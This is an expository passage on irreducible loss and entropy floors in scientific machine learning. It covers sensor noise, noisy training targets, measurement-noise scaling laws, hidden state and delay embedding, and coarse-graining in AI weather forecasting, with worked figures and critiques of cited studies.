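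Biologists face another kind of noise when they count molecules. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is by counting messenger RNA, the working copies a cell makes of its genes. Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) note in *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* that many current methods have well below a 50% chance of detecting any given molecule. A gene with five RNA copies in the cell may register as two in one measurement and zero in another. Better chemistry and deeper sequencing can remove much of this sampling noise, but even a method that detected every molecule would leave the randomness in how many copies the cell contained at that moment.

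### How many bits noise adds

Suppose that a model has learned the true brightness μ of a pixel exactly and has to predict the recorded value x. The noise is then its only source of loss. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the loss on one value is

−log₂ p(x) = ½ log₂(2πσ²) + ((x − μ)²/2σ²) log₂ e.

The average of (x − μ)² is σ², so the last term averages to ½ log₂ e, and the average loss is

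h = ½ log₂(2πeσ²).

By the rounding rule from the first section, this is also roughly the entropy of a reading rounded to one unit, as long as σ is larger than the unit. Doubling σ adds 1 bit.

A Poisson distribution with a mean of 100 is close to a normal distribution with σ² = 100. The floor for a pixel that collects 100 photons on average is therefore about ½ log₂(2πe × 100), or 5.4 bits. The table below adds a darker and a brighter pixel, and shows the effect of 4 electrons of read noise, the value used in the simulated astronomical images of *Noise and bias in square-root compression schemes* (2009). The table assumes that each photon frees one electron and that the camera records whole electrons.

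| Average photons | Shot noise | Signal-to-noise ratio (shot noise only) | Floor, shot noise only (bits) | Floor with read noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Better electronics could lower the floor by more than 2 bits in the darkest pixel but would barely change it in the brightest. The brightest pixel has the highest floor, although it gives by far the best measurement of the scene. Astronomers see this effect when they compress images for storage. The *Fpack and Funpack User's Guide* (2011) explains that long exposures of the night sky compress less well than frames with very low pixel values, because noise grows with the square root of the number of photons.

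Lossless compression is a good check on these figures, because a lossless compressor is in effect a predictor whose file size is its log loss. Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, found that the compressed size of an image is the number of noise bits per pixel plus an overhead K that depends on the algorithm. K plays the role of reducible loss. It was 0.78 bits for their best method and 1.18 for a faster one, almost regardless of how noisy the image was, and real telescope images closely followed the same rule. A 16-bit image with σ = 18 has about 6 bits of noise per pixel, so a method with K = 1 can shrink it only 2.3 times. (Their formula for the noise bits, log₂(σ√12), describes noise spread evenly over a range. Gaussian noise with the same σ has a quarter of a bit more entropy, so their best method was really about half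 a bit above the floor.)

Recording an image in finer steps raises the floor, as it did for the thermometer. *A Lossy Method for Compressing Raw CCD Images* gives the example of a 16-bit image whose steps are 60 times finer than the noise. The noise takes up about 8 of the 16 bits, so no lossless method can shrink the file to less than half its size. *Optimal Compression of Floating-point Astronomical Images Without Significant Loss of Information* (2010) points out that such images can be compressed further only by discarding some of the noise. One way is to store the square root of each count, so that the steps widen as the shot noise grows. In the simulated images of *Noise and bias in square-root compression schemes*, this reduced the entropy to 2.8 bits per pixel. Noise accounted for about 2.1 of those bits, and most of the rest came from cosmic rays, which strike the sensor at random.

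### A video stream compared with text

A 1920 × 1080 video at 30 frames a second has about 62 million pixel values a second, counting one value per pixel. If each pixel collects 100 photons on average, shot noise alone adds 334 million bits a second to the loss, even for a model that predicts the scene perfectly.

English text has roughly 1 bit of entropy per character. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters, or 25 bits, a second. The noise in the video produces entropy at about 13 million times that rate, so one second of it has as much entropy as some 550 books of 100,000 words each.

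However, few models train on raw sensor data. Streamed video of this size typically takes a few million bits a second because lossy compression removes nearly all of the noise and some fine texture. Shrinking an image also reduces noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, so researchers can learn little about camera noise from the constants they fit to small web images.

A high floor can also make progress hard to see. Suppose a model predicts 101 photons for every pixel whose true average is 100. For normal noise, an error δ in the mean adds δ²/(2σ²) nats to the loss, which here is 1/200 of a nat, or 0.007 bits. Correcting the error would lower the loss per pixel by about 0.1%, which most people would probably dismiss as negligible, but it would lower the total loss over the two million pixels of one frame by 15,000 bits.

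### Noise in the target and noise in the input

The thermometer station from the first section shows how noise in the input differs from noise in the target. A model there uses the current temperature to forecast the next hour's. Suppose the thermometer has a random error of 1 °C, which can affect the input, the target or both.

| Where the 1 °C noise enters | Floor for the next reading, whole degrees (bits) | Typical error in forecasting the actual temperature (°C) |
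|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.69 | 1.56 |
| Target only | 2.94 | 1.56 |
| Input only | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Both | 3.10 | 1.82 |

Noise in the target raises the loss floor by a quarter of a bit but doesn't worsen the forecast of the actual temperature. Noise in the input raises the floor by nearly as much, and it also worsens the forecast by removing information the model needed. The model could recover some of that information by averaging over older readings, as the next section discusses. The loss alone isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of noise. Their effects differ more in a chaotic system, because an error in the input grows with lead time while an error in the target stays the same size.

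A model trained on noisy targets can learn the noiseless signal, because the mean is the forecast with the lowest squared error and noise that averages to zero doesn't change the mean. Lehtinen and colleagues use the example of unreliable readings of a room's temperature. If 10,000 readings have independent errors of about 1 °C each, their average is typically within 0.01 °C of the true temperature. A new reading will still differ from that average by about 1 °C, so the measured squared error never falls below about 1 °C², even though the average is a hundred times as accurate as a single reading.

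Lehtinen and colleagues tested this on photographs. A network usually learns to remove noise by training with a noisy picture as the input and the clean picture as the target. They replaced the clean picture with a second noisy copy that had independent noise. With noise of 25 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, the network trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels (a logarithmic measure of accuracy) and the one trained on noisy targets scored 31.61. Both scores correspond to a typical error of about 6.7 levels.

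The two networks were equally good, but their losses would differ greatly. With a typical error of 6.7 levels, the squared error is about 45 when measured against clean pictures and about 670 against noisy ones. The second figure is 15 times as large because noise in the target adds 25². Lehtinen and colleagues report that the loss with noisy targets did not fall during training, although the network was learning.

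Noisy targets can even be the better choice when exposures are expensive. The researchers fixed a budget of 2,000 noisy exposures and compared three ways of spending it:

- They photographed 100 scenes 20 times each, and for each scene averaged 19 exposures into a clean target for the remaining one.
- They used the same exposures but trained on every pairing of two noisy ones, which improved the result by several tenths of a decibel.
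- They photographed 1,000 scenes twice each, which improved it by several tenths more.

The method works only if the noise in the target averages to zero. Very bright pixels break this condition, because the sensor cuts off any value above its maximum and so lowers the average. Random text printed over the pictures breaks it too. Training with squared error pulled the results towards the average colour of the text, but training with absolute error recovered the pictures. Absolute error finds the median, and most pixels still had their original colour. A model trained on readings from a thermometer that always reads 1 °C too high would predict temperatures 1 °C too high, and more readings from the same thermometer would not reveal the error.

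The method also needs two independent noisy copies of each scene. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) needs only one if the statistics of the noise are known. It adds a second dose of the same kind of noise to the noisy picture Y and trains a network to predict Y from the doubly noisy version Z. On average, the two doses contribute equally to Z. The best prediction of Y is therefore halfway between Z and the best estimate of the clean picture, so doubling the network's output and subtracting Z gives that estimate. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) continues this line of work by generating clean samples from noisy datasets.

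None of these methods removes the effect of noise in the input. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and a network trained on squared error outputs their average. *Noisier2Noise* notes that training on clean targets leaves this uncertainty unchanged. In the photograph experiment, clean targets did not reduce the remaining error of 6.7 levels, which comes from this uncertainty and the network's imperfections.

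### A scaling law for measurement noise

Noise in the target raises the loss even when a model learns just as much, so loss is a poor way to compare models trained at different noise levels. Gowri and colleagues instead took a trained model's representation of a cell (the list of numbers with which it summarises the cell) and estimated its mutual information with a variable hidden from the model during training, which is the number of bits of information the representation carries about that variable. The hidden variables for their four single-cell datasets were the age of the embryo, the proteins on the cell's surface, the gene activity of a related cell, and the gene activity of a neighbouring cell.

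They derive the expected effect of noise from a Gaussian channel, a standard model of communication over a noisy line:

1. The cell's true state X is the hidden variable Y plus other variation U.
2. The instrument records Z = √η X + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and η is the signal-to-noise ratio.
3. Dividing Z by √η gives Y plus a disturbance with variance σ_U² + 1/η.
4. The information that a Gaussian channel carries is half the logarithm of one plus the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. So I(η) = ½ log₂(1 + σ_Y²/(σ_U² + 1/η)).

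As η grows, the information approaches a maximum, I_max = ½ log₂(1 + σ_Y²/σ_U²). Writing η̄ for 1/σ_U² turns the formula into

I(η) = I_max − ½ log₂[(η/η̄ + 1)/(η/η̄ + 2^(−2·I_max))].

At very low η, the representation carries almost no information about the hidden variable. As η increases, the information rises by up to half a bit with each doubling, then levels off around η̄, where it is less than half a bit below its maximum. In sequencing, η is proportional to the number of molecules counted per cell, because a Poisson count with mean λ has a signal-to-noise ratio of λ²/λ = λ.

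To simulate noisier instruments, Gowri and colleagues randomly discarded some of the counted molecules and trained models on the rest. They compared two simple linear methods with two neural networks. The networks were Geneformer, a transformer, and scVI, an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) with a built-in model of counting noise. They also added blur or noise to photographs and to microscope images of kidney cells, and randomly swapped amino acids in about 63,000 coronavirus spike proteins. In total they fitted 1,670 models, which gave 193 curves of information against noise. The formula fit these curves with an average R² of 0.979.

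The protein models tolerated errors in about one amino acid per thousand, a much higher rate than in modern sequencing. The single-cell models had no such tolerance, and most lost information steadily as molecule counts fell. For each single-cell task, Gowri and colleagues calculated a saturation point, the number of molecules per cell at which a model reaches 90% of I_max.

| Hidden variable | Molecules per cell in the data | Saturation point, Geneformer | Saturation point, scVI |
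|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the embryo | 2,500 | 2,572 | 2,816 |
| Related cell | 2,580 | 4,213 | 5,073 |
| Neighbouring cell | 367 | 2,212 | 5,000 |
| Surface proteins | 8,100 | 8,090 | 44,959 |

These figures, from the supplement, put Geneformer below its saturation point on three of the four datasets, although the shortfall for embryo age is within the margin of error. The main text describes it as above that point on all four. Geneformer saturates early partly because it has less information to lose, as its I_max was 0.4 to 1.4 bits lower than scVI's. For most models and tasks, fewer than 10,000 cells were enough to come within 1 bit of the limit set by the number of cells. The datasets were larger than that, so counting more molecules in each cell would probably help more than adding cells.

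The high R² is weaker evidence for the derivation than it looks, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many smooth S-shaped curves. I_max is also an extrapolation, since discarding molecules only adds noise to already noisy data and nobody has a noiseless measurement to compare it with. Gowri and colleagues say it is still an open question why a formula that is exact for a single Gaussian variable should fit data with thousands of genes.

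### When lost information raises the floor

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, put damage to the data into the same formula as model size and dataset size. They define the information resolution ρ as the share of the input's information about the target that survives the damage, I(X′;Y)/I(X;Y), where X is the original input and X′ the damaged one. Their law is

L = A/N^α + (B/D^β) ρ^(−ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ,

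where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data and E is the floor for undamaged data. The other letters are fitted constants. If ρ = 1, this is an ordinary scaling law. If ρ is lower, the data term grows and so does the floor.

More data can make up for the first effect but not the second. With values close to those Han and colleagues fitted in their clinical test (ν = 0.12, β = 0.32), losing half the information increases the data term by 9%, which 30% more data would offset. The floor stays higher however much data there is. Han and colleagues criticise earlier scaling laws that model noisy data for keeping the floor fixed, which implies that enough bad data is as good as clean data.

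For log loss, the rise in the floor follows from the definition of mutual information:

H(Y|X′) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(X′;Y) = (1 − ρ) I(X;Y).

So μ should be 1 and κ should equal I(X;Y), whether or not the damage is random. Han and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they describe other values of μ as an empirical adjustment.

The researchers tested the law on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. The models used 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. The researchers added noise to the measurements, calculated ρ from the signal-to-noise ratio, and used the law to predict the data exponent β and the floor at each noise level.

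| ρ | β, fitted | β, predicted | Floor, fitted | Floor, predicted | Fitted floor in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 2.65 | 2.78 | 2.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.244 | 0.251 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 3.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.193 | 0.182 | 5.14 | 4.78 | 4.15 |

The new law did much better than the two earlier laws they compared it with, which predicted floors between 1.8 and 2.4. The errors in β are 3% to 6%, a little more than the 3% that Han and colleagues claim.

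A more serious problem is that the fitted floors are too high to be the irreducible log loss of the outcome. Whether a patient dies is a yes-or-no outcome, and a model that always answers 50% has a log loss of 0.69 nats, so no floor for this task can be higher than that. The fitted floors are several times higher, and even the one for clean data is about 1.5. The constant κ was 3.1, although I(X;Y) can't exceed 0.69 either. The supplement also lists different fitted floors for the same noise levels, and the two sets differ by more than the prediction errors. The test is therefore consistent with a floor that rises with noise, which the theory guarantees anyway, but it can't show that the formula predicts the size of the rise.

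One result from Han and colleagues' language experiments seems to contradict the law. When they corrupted the text by merging tokens, so that several different tokens shared one label, the log loss went down. This happened because merging changes the target as well as the input. If four next tokens are equally likely, the minimum loss is 2 bits, and merging them into two pairs lowers it to 1 bit. Merging also blurs the context, which raises the floor, but in these experiments the easier target evidently had the larger effect. A fair comparison would add the bits needed to identify the original token within its merged group. By the rules of entropy, the floor for that total can't be lower than the floor for the original text.

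Han and colleagues also write that perplexity rose as the log loss fell. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss, so the two can't move in opposite directions on the same predictions. Either Han and colleagues computed the two on different targets or one of the reported trends is wrong.

### A floor in simulated data

A computer simulation has no photon-counting noise or read noise, and the same inputs always give the same output. The conditional entropy of the output given the inputs is therefore zero, so a model of the simulation might seem able to improve forever.

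Różański and Ting (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra*, trained transformers to imitate a physics program that calculates how bright a star is at each wavelength. The inputs were 100 properties, including the star's temperature, surface gravity and chemical composition. A tenfold increase in the number of simulated spectra cut the mean squared error by a factor of 22. A tenfold increase in computing power, with model and dataset size chosen to match, cut it by a factor of about 7. Różański and Ting fitted these trends with power laws that have no constant term.

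They argue that the trends must end somewhere, partly because the program solves its equations with limited precision. This typically leaves errors of about 10⁻⁵ in the brightness, on a scale where the star's smooth background is 1, which puts a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰ on the squared error. They project that an emulator with a billion parameters, trained on 3.6 million spectra, would reach a squared error of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, or a typical error of about 10⁻⁴. They describe this as already approaching the limit, though it is still ten times the solver's error. If the error kept falling at the fastest rate they measured, closing the gap would take about 260 times more computing power, and they expect slower progress beyond about three million spectra. There is good reason to expect a floor at the solver's precision, but nobody has reached it.

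Strictly speaking, this floor is reducible. The inputs and the program determine the rounding errors, so a model that reproduced the program's arithmetic step by step could predict them. For any model that learns only the smooth relation between a star's properties and its light, the errors behave like noise in the target.

A model can also be more accurate than the solver that generated its training data. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained networks only on the output of low-accuracy solvers for equations of physics. In some settings the networks came closer than those solvers to a more accurate reference. Koehler and Thuerey attribute this to the networks learning smoother dynamics, or accumulating errors more favourably, over many forecast steps. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) accordingly treats the solver that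 generates the training data and the solver that serves as the reference as separate choices.

For real stars, measurement noise from the telescope limits prediction accuracy more than solver error does. Różański and Ting note that observed spectra rarely have a signal-to-noise ratio above 100. A ratio of 100 means an error of about 1% in each value, a thousand times the solver's error.

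## Prediction when part of the state is not observed

A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its velocity. If the pendulum takes two seconds per cycle and always reaches the same height, the photograph leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is moving left or right. The velocity is hidden state, a part of the system that affects what happens next but is missing from the model's inputs. Hidden state raises the entropy floor by the information it would add about the target, given those inputs.

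A second photograph, taken slightly earlier, removes most of this uncertainty. For small swings without friction, the angle one interval ahead is

θ(t+τ) = 2 cos(2πτ/T) θ(t) − θ(t−τ),

where τ is the time between photographs and T is the two-second period. The formula needs no velocity, because the older angle takes its place.

How well two photographs predict the pendulum's motion depends on the interval between them. Photographs one second apart are mirror images whatever the velocity, so the second adds no information. Photographs 1/30 of a second apart reveal the velocity, but small measurement errors then have a large effect on the forecast. If each measured angle is off by about 0.1°, the forecast for half a second after the second photograph is off by about 1.35°. With photographs half a second apart, the same forecast is off by only 0.1°.

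### When history can replace missing variables

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that past readings of one quantity can often replace the unmeasured variables. Lorenz's 1963 convection model, for example, has three variables, but an instrument might record only x. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) illustrates the idea by plotting each value of x against two earlier values. The points trace out an attractor (the set of states that a system settles into), just as the three original variables do.

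*Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) gives conditions under which a list of readings determines a system's state, and therefore its future. If the possible states form a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d without edges, then for a typical choice of measured quantity, M readings at equal intervals are enough when M is greater than 2d.

A closed loop, which has d = 1, shows where the number 2d comes from. A loop drawn on paper (M = 2) may cross itself, and two different states produce the same pair of readings at the crossing. In three dimensions (M = 3), shifting one strand slightly separates it from the other.

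Later versions of the theorem cover the fractal attractors of chaotic systems. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so five readings of x are enough. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) shows that about half as many readings, or three for the Lorenz attractor, are enough if we ignore a set of states with probability zero.

Without noise, hidden variables do not increase the irreducible loss in the long run. With a fine enough scale and the whole past available, this loss is about 1.3 bits per time unit for the Lorenz system, all of it due to chaos, whether the instrument records x alone or all three variables.

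The history of a measured quantity determines the full state only if the quantity is a suitable one. Lorenz's equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so every solution has a mirror image with the same z at all times. A record of z is enough to forecast z, but even an unlimited record leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the sign of x, which is the direction in which the fluid turns.

Noise is a more common problem. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) points out that the theorem's conditions do not account for it. The theorem guarantees that different states give different lists of readings, but the lists may be almost identical for states that are far apart. *Stabilizing Embedology* notes that a small error in the readings can then become an arbitrarily large error in the reconstructed state. The photographs taken 1/30 of a second apart are a mild example.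 Researchers usually take more readings than the minimum for this reason, and *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) stresses the need to choose the delay and the number of readings carefully when the data are noisy.

### When more history stops helping

Past readings also become less useful if the hidden quantity keeps changing at random. Suppose a quantity takes a random step of variance 1 every minute, and an instrument reads it once a minute with independent noise of variance 1. The model has to predict the next reading without seeing the true value.

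1. Let F be the variance of the error in the model's estimate of the current value. The next random step adds 1, so the variance for the value one minute ahead is P = F + 1.
2. When the next reading arrives, the best new estimate averages the forecast and the reading, with more weight on the more precise one. Its error variance is F = P/(P + 1).
3. After many readings, P settles to a constant. Combining the two equations gives P = P/(P + 1) + 1, or P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618.
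4. The next reading contains its own noise, so its variance around the best forecast is P + 1, or 2.618.

A predictor given the true current value would have an error variance of only 2, from one random step and the noise in one reading. Not observing that value therefore adds ½ log₂(2.618/2), or 0.19 bits per reading, to the loss.

This procedure is a simple case of the Kalman filter, a standard method in navigation and control. The best forecast gives the latest reading a weight of 0.618, the one before it 0.236, the one before that 0.090, and so on.

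| What the predictor knows | Variance of the next reading | Cost of not knowing the true value (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 3.000 | 0.292 |
| Last two readings | 2.667 | 0.208 |
| Last three readings | 2.625 | 0.196 |
| Last four readings | 2.619 | 0.195 |
| All past readings | 2.618 | 0.194 |
| True current value | 2.000 | 0 |

Readings older than the last three add almost nothing to the prediction. A second instrument of the same quality would help more, because its noise is independent of the first one's. It would lower the variance of the first instrument's next reading to 2.366 and the excess loss to 0.12 bits.

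### How dropped variables return

Physicists call it coarse-graining when they drop variables, small scales or short times from a description of a system. In the 1960s, Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out what happens to the equations for the variables that remain. A system with two variables is enough to show the result. Suppose that we keep u and drop v, and that they evolve together as

u(n+1) = a u(n) + b v(n),
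v(n+1) = c u(n) + d v(n).

Applying the second equation repeatedly expresses v(n) in terms of past values of u and the starting value v(0). Substituting that into the first equation gives

u(n+1) = a u(n) + bc [u(n−1) + d u(n−2) + d² u(n−3) + …] + b dⁿ v(0).

Only the starting value of v remains. The next u depends on the present u, a weighted sum of older values of u (the memory), and a term set by the unmeasured v(0). Someone who sees only u at the start would treat this last term as random, although the system is deterministic.

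In *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, Chorin and Stinis derive the general version, which has the same structure for nonlinear systems with any number of variables. They stress that it is exact. Their example is a billiard table with only three balls tracked. One tracked ball hits an untracked ball, which later hits another tracked ball. The second collision depends on the first, so a description of only the tracked balls has to include their past.

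The weights in the memory term depend on how the noise at one time correlates with the noise at later times. If the dropped variables fluctuate much faster than the ones we keep, these correlations die out almost at once and the memory nearly vanishes. Chorin and Stinis complain that researchers often assume this without justification. They cite evidence that, in one chaotic equation, the length of the memory varies greatly with which variables we keep.

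Replacing the dropped variables with their average effect can give badly wrong forecasts. Chorin and Stinis tested this on two coupled oscillators. They fixed the initial position and momentum of one and drew those of the other from its long-run distribution. The true average over many runs oscillated at first, then died away as the initial values became less informative. The solution of the equations with averaged effects oscillated forever, so a model built on them would keep predicting oscillations long after the best forecast had become the long-run average.

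*Surrogate Trajectories Along Probability Flows* (2026) notes that the memory term is exact but intractable to compute in practice. A network may be able to learn the term from data if it receives a long history, but not if it receives only the present. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) traces the remaining error of the best present-only model to the terms that model omits.

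The noise term differs from the entropy floor. In the two-variable example, u(0) and u(1) together determine v(0), so a predictor with both readings has nothing left to treat as random. But when the dropped variables are numerous and chaotic, a few noisy readings cannot determine them. *Dimension reduction for systems with slow relaxation* (2016) cautions that the labels "memory" and "noise" come from the physics of systems near equilibrium and may not suit other systems, such as the evaporation process it studies.

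### Hidden objects and intentions in video

A camera records only the surfaces that face it, so most of the state of any scene is hidden. If a ball rolls behind a sofa, the current frame doesn't show it. Earlier frames show its speed and direction, so a model with a long enough memory can predict roughly when and where it will come out. A model that receives only the current frame can't predict that the ball will reappear.

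Intentions are harder to recover. Suppose that, judging by the current frame, a pedestrian at a kerb is equally likely to cross or wait, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If a turn of the head in the previous second raises the probability of crossing to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty depends on what is happening in the pedestrian's brain, and a better camera pointed at the street could not remove all of it.

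The bit that describes the pedestrian's intention is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of bits a second that sensor noise can add to raw video, so a model could ignore it and barely change its average loss. However, its forecast of the street would be much worse. A model trained on squared error would average the possible outcomes and predict a faint pedestrian in both places.

### Weather models that do better with less data

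According to the Mori-Zwanzig argument, dropping variables makes a system harder to predict from its present state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the opposite in trained networks. Their main experiment used the two-scale Lorenz 96 model, a simplified atmosphere arranged in a ring. Its 8 slow variables, X, represent large-scale weather. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables, Y, which represent small-scale motions and change about ten times as quickly. One unit of model time corresponds to about five days.

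The researchers simulated ten million steps of 36 minutes each and used nine million of them to train 12 networks. Six networks received only X, and six received both X and Y. Each used a time step of 36 minutes, three hours or six hours. For each combination of inputs and time step, one network learned to predict the next state and another the previous one. All 12 had the same architecture and were trained to minimize squared error, after an extensive search for good training settings.

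The network that received only X, in six-hour steps, is the closest to a real AI weather model, because weather archives also leave out small and fast motions. The network that received X and Y, in 36-minute steps, had the simulation's complete data. But when the networks ran on their own output, it forecast X about seven times worse than the network that received only X.

In the true system, a tiny error, measured in X, doubles about every four hours because the fast variables amplify it. The network trained on complete data reproduced this rate fairly well, but in the network given only X in six-hour steps, errors took about 30 hours to double. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small motions but not their rapid error growth. They think this helps explain why AI weather models work at all, given a 1994 estimate that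 forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

The complete-data networks also showed the fast growth of tiny errors that Selz and Craig found missing from AI weather models. Since all 12 networks shared one architecture and loss function, the difference between them must come from the training data. This counts against the theory that AI models lack the butterfly effect mainly because squared error makes them predict blurred averages.

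Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its useful range falls from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network, which fits the same pattern for real weather.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to "backcast", or predict earlier weather from later weather. On ERA5 data, a network similar to Pangu-Weather gave useful predictions of the 500 hPa height for 9.1 days forward and 6.5 days backward. Backcasts were also less accurate than forecasts for PlaSim, a simplified climate model, and the gap was largest in the tropics for most of the variables tested.

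They found this surprising because running the equations of a dissipative system backwards usually fails at once. Friction and heat conduction smooth out small differences, so in reverse those differences grow rapidly. In a metal bar, a temperature pattern half as wide fades four times as fast, so in reverse an error of that width grows four times as fast. In Lorenz's 1963 system, the strongest contraction is 16 times as fast as the strongest growth, so errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the Lorenz 96 equations in reverse, the solution blew up within a few simulated days.

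The networks can backcast partly because they learn which state usually came before the present one instead of reversing the equations. Their data also contain only states that the system visits, and coarse-graining removes the small scales where dissipation is strongest. In the Lorenz 96 experiment, backcasts worked for the networks with coarse data but blew up for the network with complete data.

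Information theory makes successful backcasting less surprising. In a process whose statistics don't change over time, the weather now and the weather in a day's time have the same joint distribution as the weather a day ago and the weather now. The entropy of a single weather map is also the same on every date. Subtracting it from the joint entropy gives

H(past | present) = H(future | present).

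The log loss floor for the full set of recorded variables is therefore the same for predicting forward and backward in time. This equality need not hold for squared error or for individual variables, so it is compatible with the gap between 9.1 and 6.5 days. But the present values of the recorded variables carry as much information about yesterday's values as about tomorrow's, and a network trained to predict one can also be trained to predict the other.

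Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a stationary process driven by simple random noise, like the thermometer readings in the first section, is exactly as predictable backwards as forwards. By the Mori-Zwanzig argument, coarse-grained data from a deterministic system behave statistically like a random process, which would make them easier to predict backwards.

### Can extra inputs make the best forecast worse?

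An extra input can never raise the floor for either log loss or squared error, because a predictor that receives X and Y can always ignore Y. The sevenfold difference must therefore come from reducible loss in the complete-data network's forecasts.

The single-step errors from exact inputs confirm this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report these errors only for X, so the target is the same in both columns.

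| Time step | Error in X, network given X | Error in X, network given X and Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 0.038 | 6.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.026 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 6 hours | 0.048 | 0.29 | 6.0 |

The simulation is deterministic, so the irreducible loss in the right-hand network column is essentially zero. The solver that generated the data comes close to this when used as a predictor. Nearly all of the 0.038 is therefore reducible. For the network given only X, some of the 0.0056 is probably irreducible, because the unobserved Y variables affect the next X.

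These errors also show that much of the gap existed before the networks ran on their own output. A likely reason is that the complete-data networks had to predict all 264 variables, only 8 of which were slow. If every variable counted equally, the slow ones made up 3% of the training loss, and a network of fixed size would use most of its capacity on the fast variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead emphasise rapid error growth, which probably widens the gap over many steps.

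Step-by-step forecasting has a further disadvantage, because a deterministic network that runs on its own output follows a single trajectory. If errors grow quickly, that trajectory soon differs from the average of the possible futures, which has the lowest expected squared error. A model with slower, smoother dynamics can score better simply because its trajectory stays closer to that average. Step-by-step scores therefore depend on the forecasting method as well as on the information in the data.

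The four Pangu-Weather networks start from the same kind of weather map, with the same variables on the same grid. The irreducible loss of a two-day forecast depends on that map and the lead time, not on whether a model takes 2 steps or 48. The fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days must also come from reducible loss.

Repeated steps are a likely source of error. *Pangu-Weather* (2022) reports that accuracy fell rapidly when the 6-hour network ran 28 times to produce a seven-day forecast. Its developers therefore use the longest steps first, so a 23-hour forecast takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) also describes the four networks as a way to reduce repetition.

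Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, studied why errors grow so quickly when a model's forecasts are fed back in as inputs. They adapted Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft, to the region around Taiwan. Its one-step forecasts looked realistic, but a simple classifier could distinguish them from real weather maps with nearly 100% accuracy. The model had trained only on real maps, so from the second step onwards its inputs differed from its training data. Errors grew much more slowly when the model forecast each lead time directly instead of step by step. Cai and Lin then trained the model further on its own one-step outputs, which cut its seven-day errors by 12% to 14% for the four main variables. This training used the same weather data as before, so this part of the loss was reducible without new information.

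Step length isn't the whole explanation either. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that Aurora avoids severe degradation with six-hour steps, apparently because its developers also trained it on forecasts of several steps. In the Lorenz 96 experiment, shortening the step from six hours to 36 minutes hardly changed the rate of error growth in networks that saw only X. The decline in Pangu-Weather may therefore have a different cause from the sevenfold gap in Lorenz 96. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the 1-hour network develops unphysical behaviour near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales. They cannot yet separate these faults from learned dynamics.

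The experiments give good evidence that coarser data can produce better forecasts of the large scales, at least for networks of this size trained in this way. A developer who wants a useful ten-day forecast has reason to leave out fast motions that the network can't model accurately. But a larger network, a loss function that gives more weight to X, or training on longer forecasts might reverse the result.

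A direct test would give a network both X and Y and train it to predict only X. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not run this test, since each of their networks predicted the same variables it received. If the network given both X and Y had a lower error at some lead time than the network given only X, the difference would be a lower bound on the error caused by not observing Y, provided that the X-only network was already close to its lowest achievable error.

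Nobody knows how much a complete record of the real atmosphere's small scales would lower the irreducible loss of a ten-day forecast. If Lorenz's 1969 argument is right, the benefit would shrink quickly as the lead time approached two weeks.

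## Estimating the entropy floor from scaling laws

Researchers estimate the entropy floor of ERA5 or of a video archive by training models of increasing size, measuring how the loss falls, and extrapolating to an infinitely large model. They can't compute the floor directly because that would require the true distribution of the data. The extrapolated loss is a fitted constant, written L∞ or E. How close it comes to the floor depends on the range of model sizes, the amount of data and the choice of formula.

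### Fitting a power law plus a constant

Fitting the scaling law from the first section, L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, to a set of trained models takes four steps.

1. Train each model on the same kind of data and measure its loss on examples held back from training.
2. Guess a value for L∞ and subtract it from every loss. If the guess is right, the remainder is the reducible loss.
3. Plot the logarithm of the remainder against the logarithm of x. The right guess gives a straight line with slope −α. If the guess is too low, the points level off at the right-hand end, because the remainder still contains part of the floor. If it is too high, they bend downwards.
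4. Adjust L∞, x₀ and α until the squared differences between the formula and the measurements are as small as possible.

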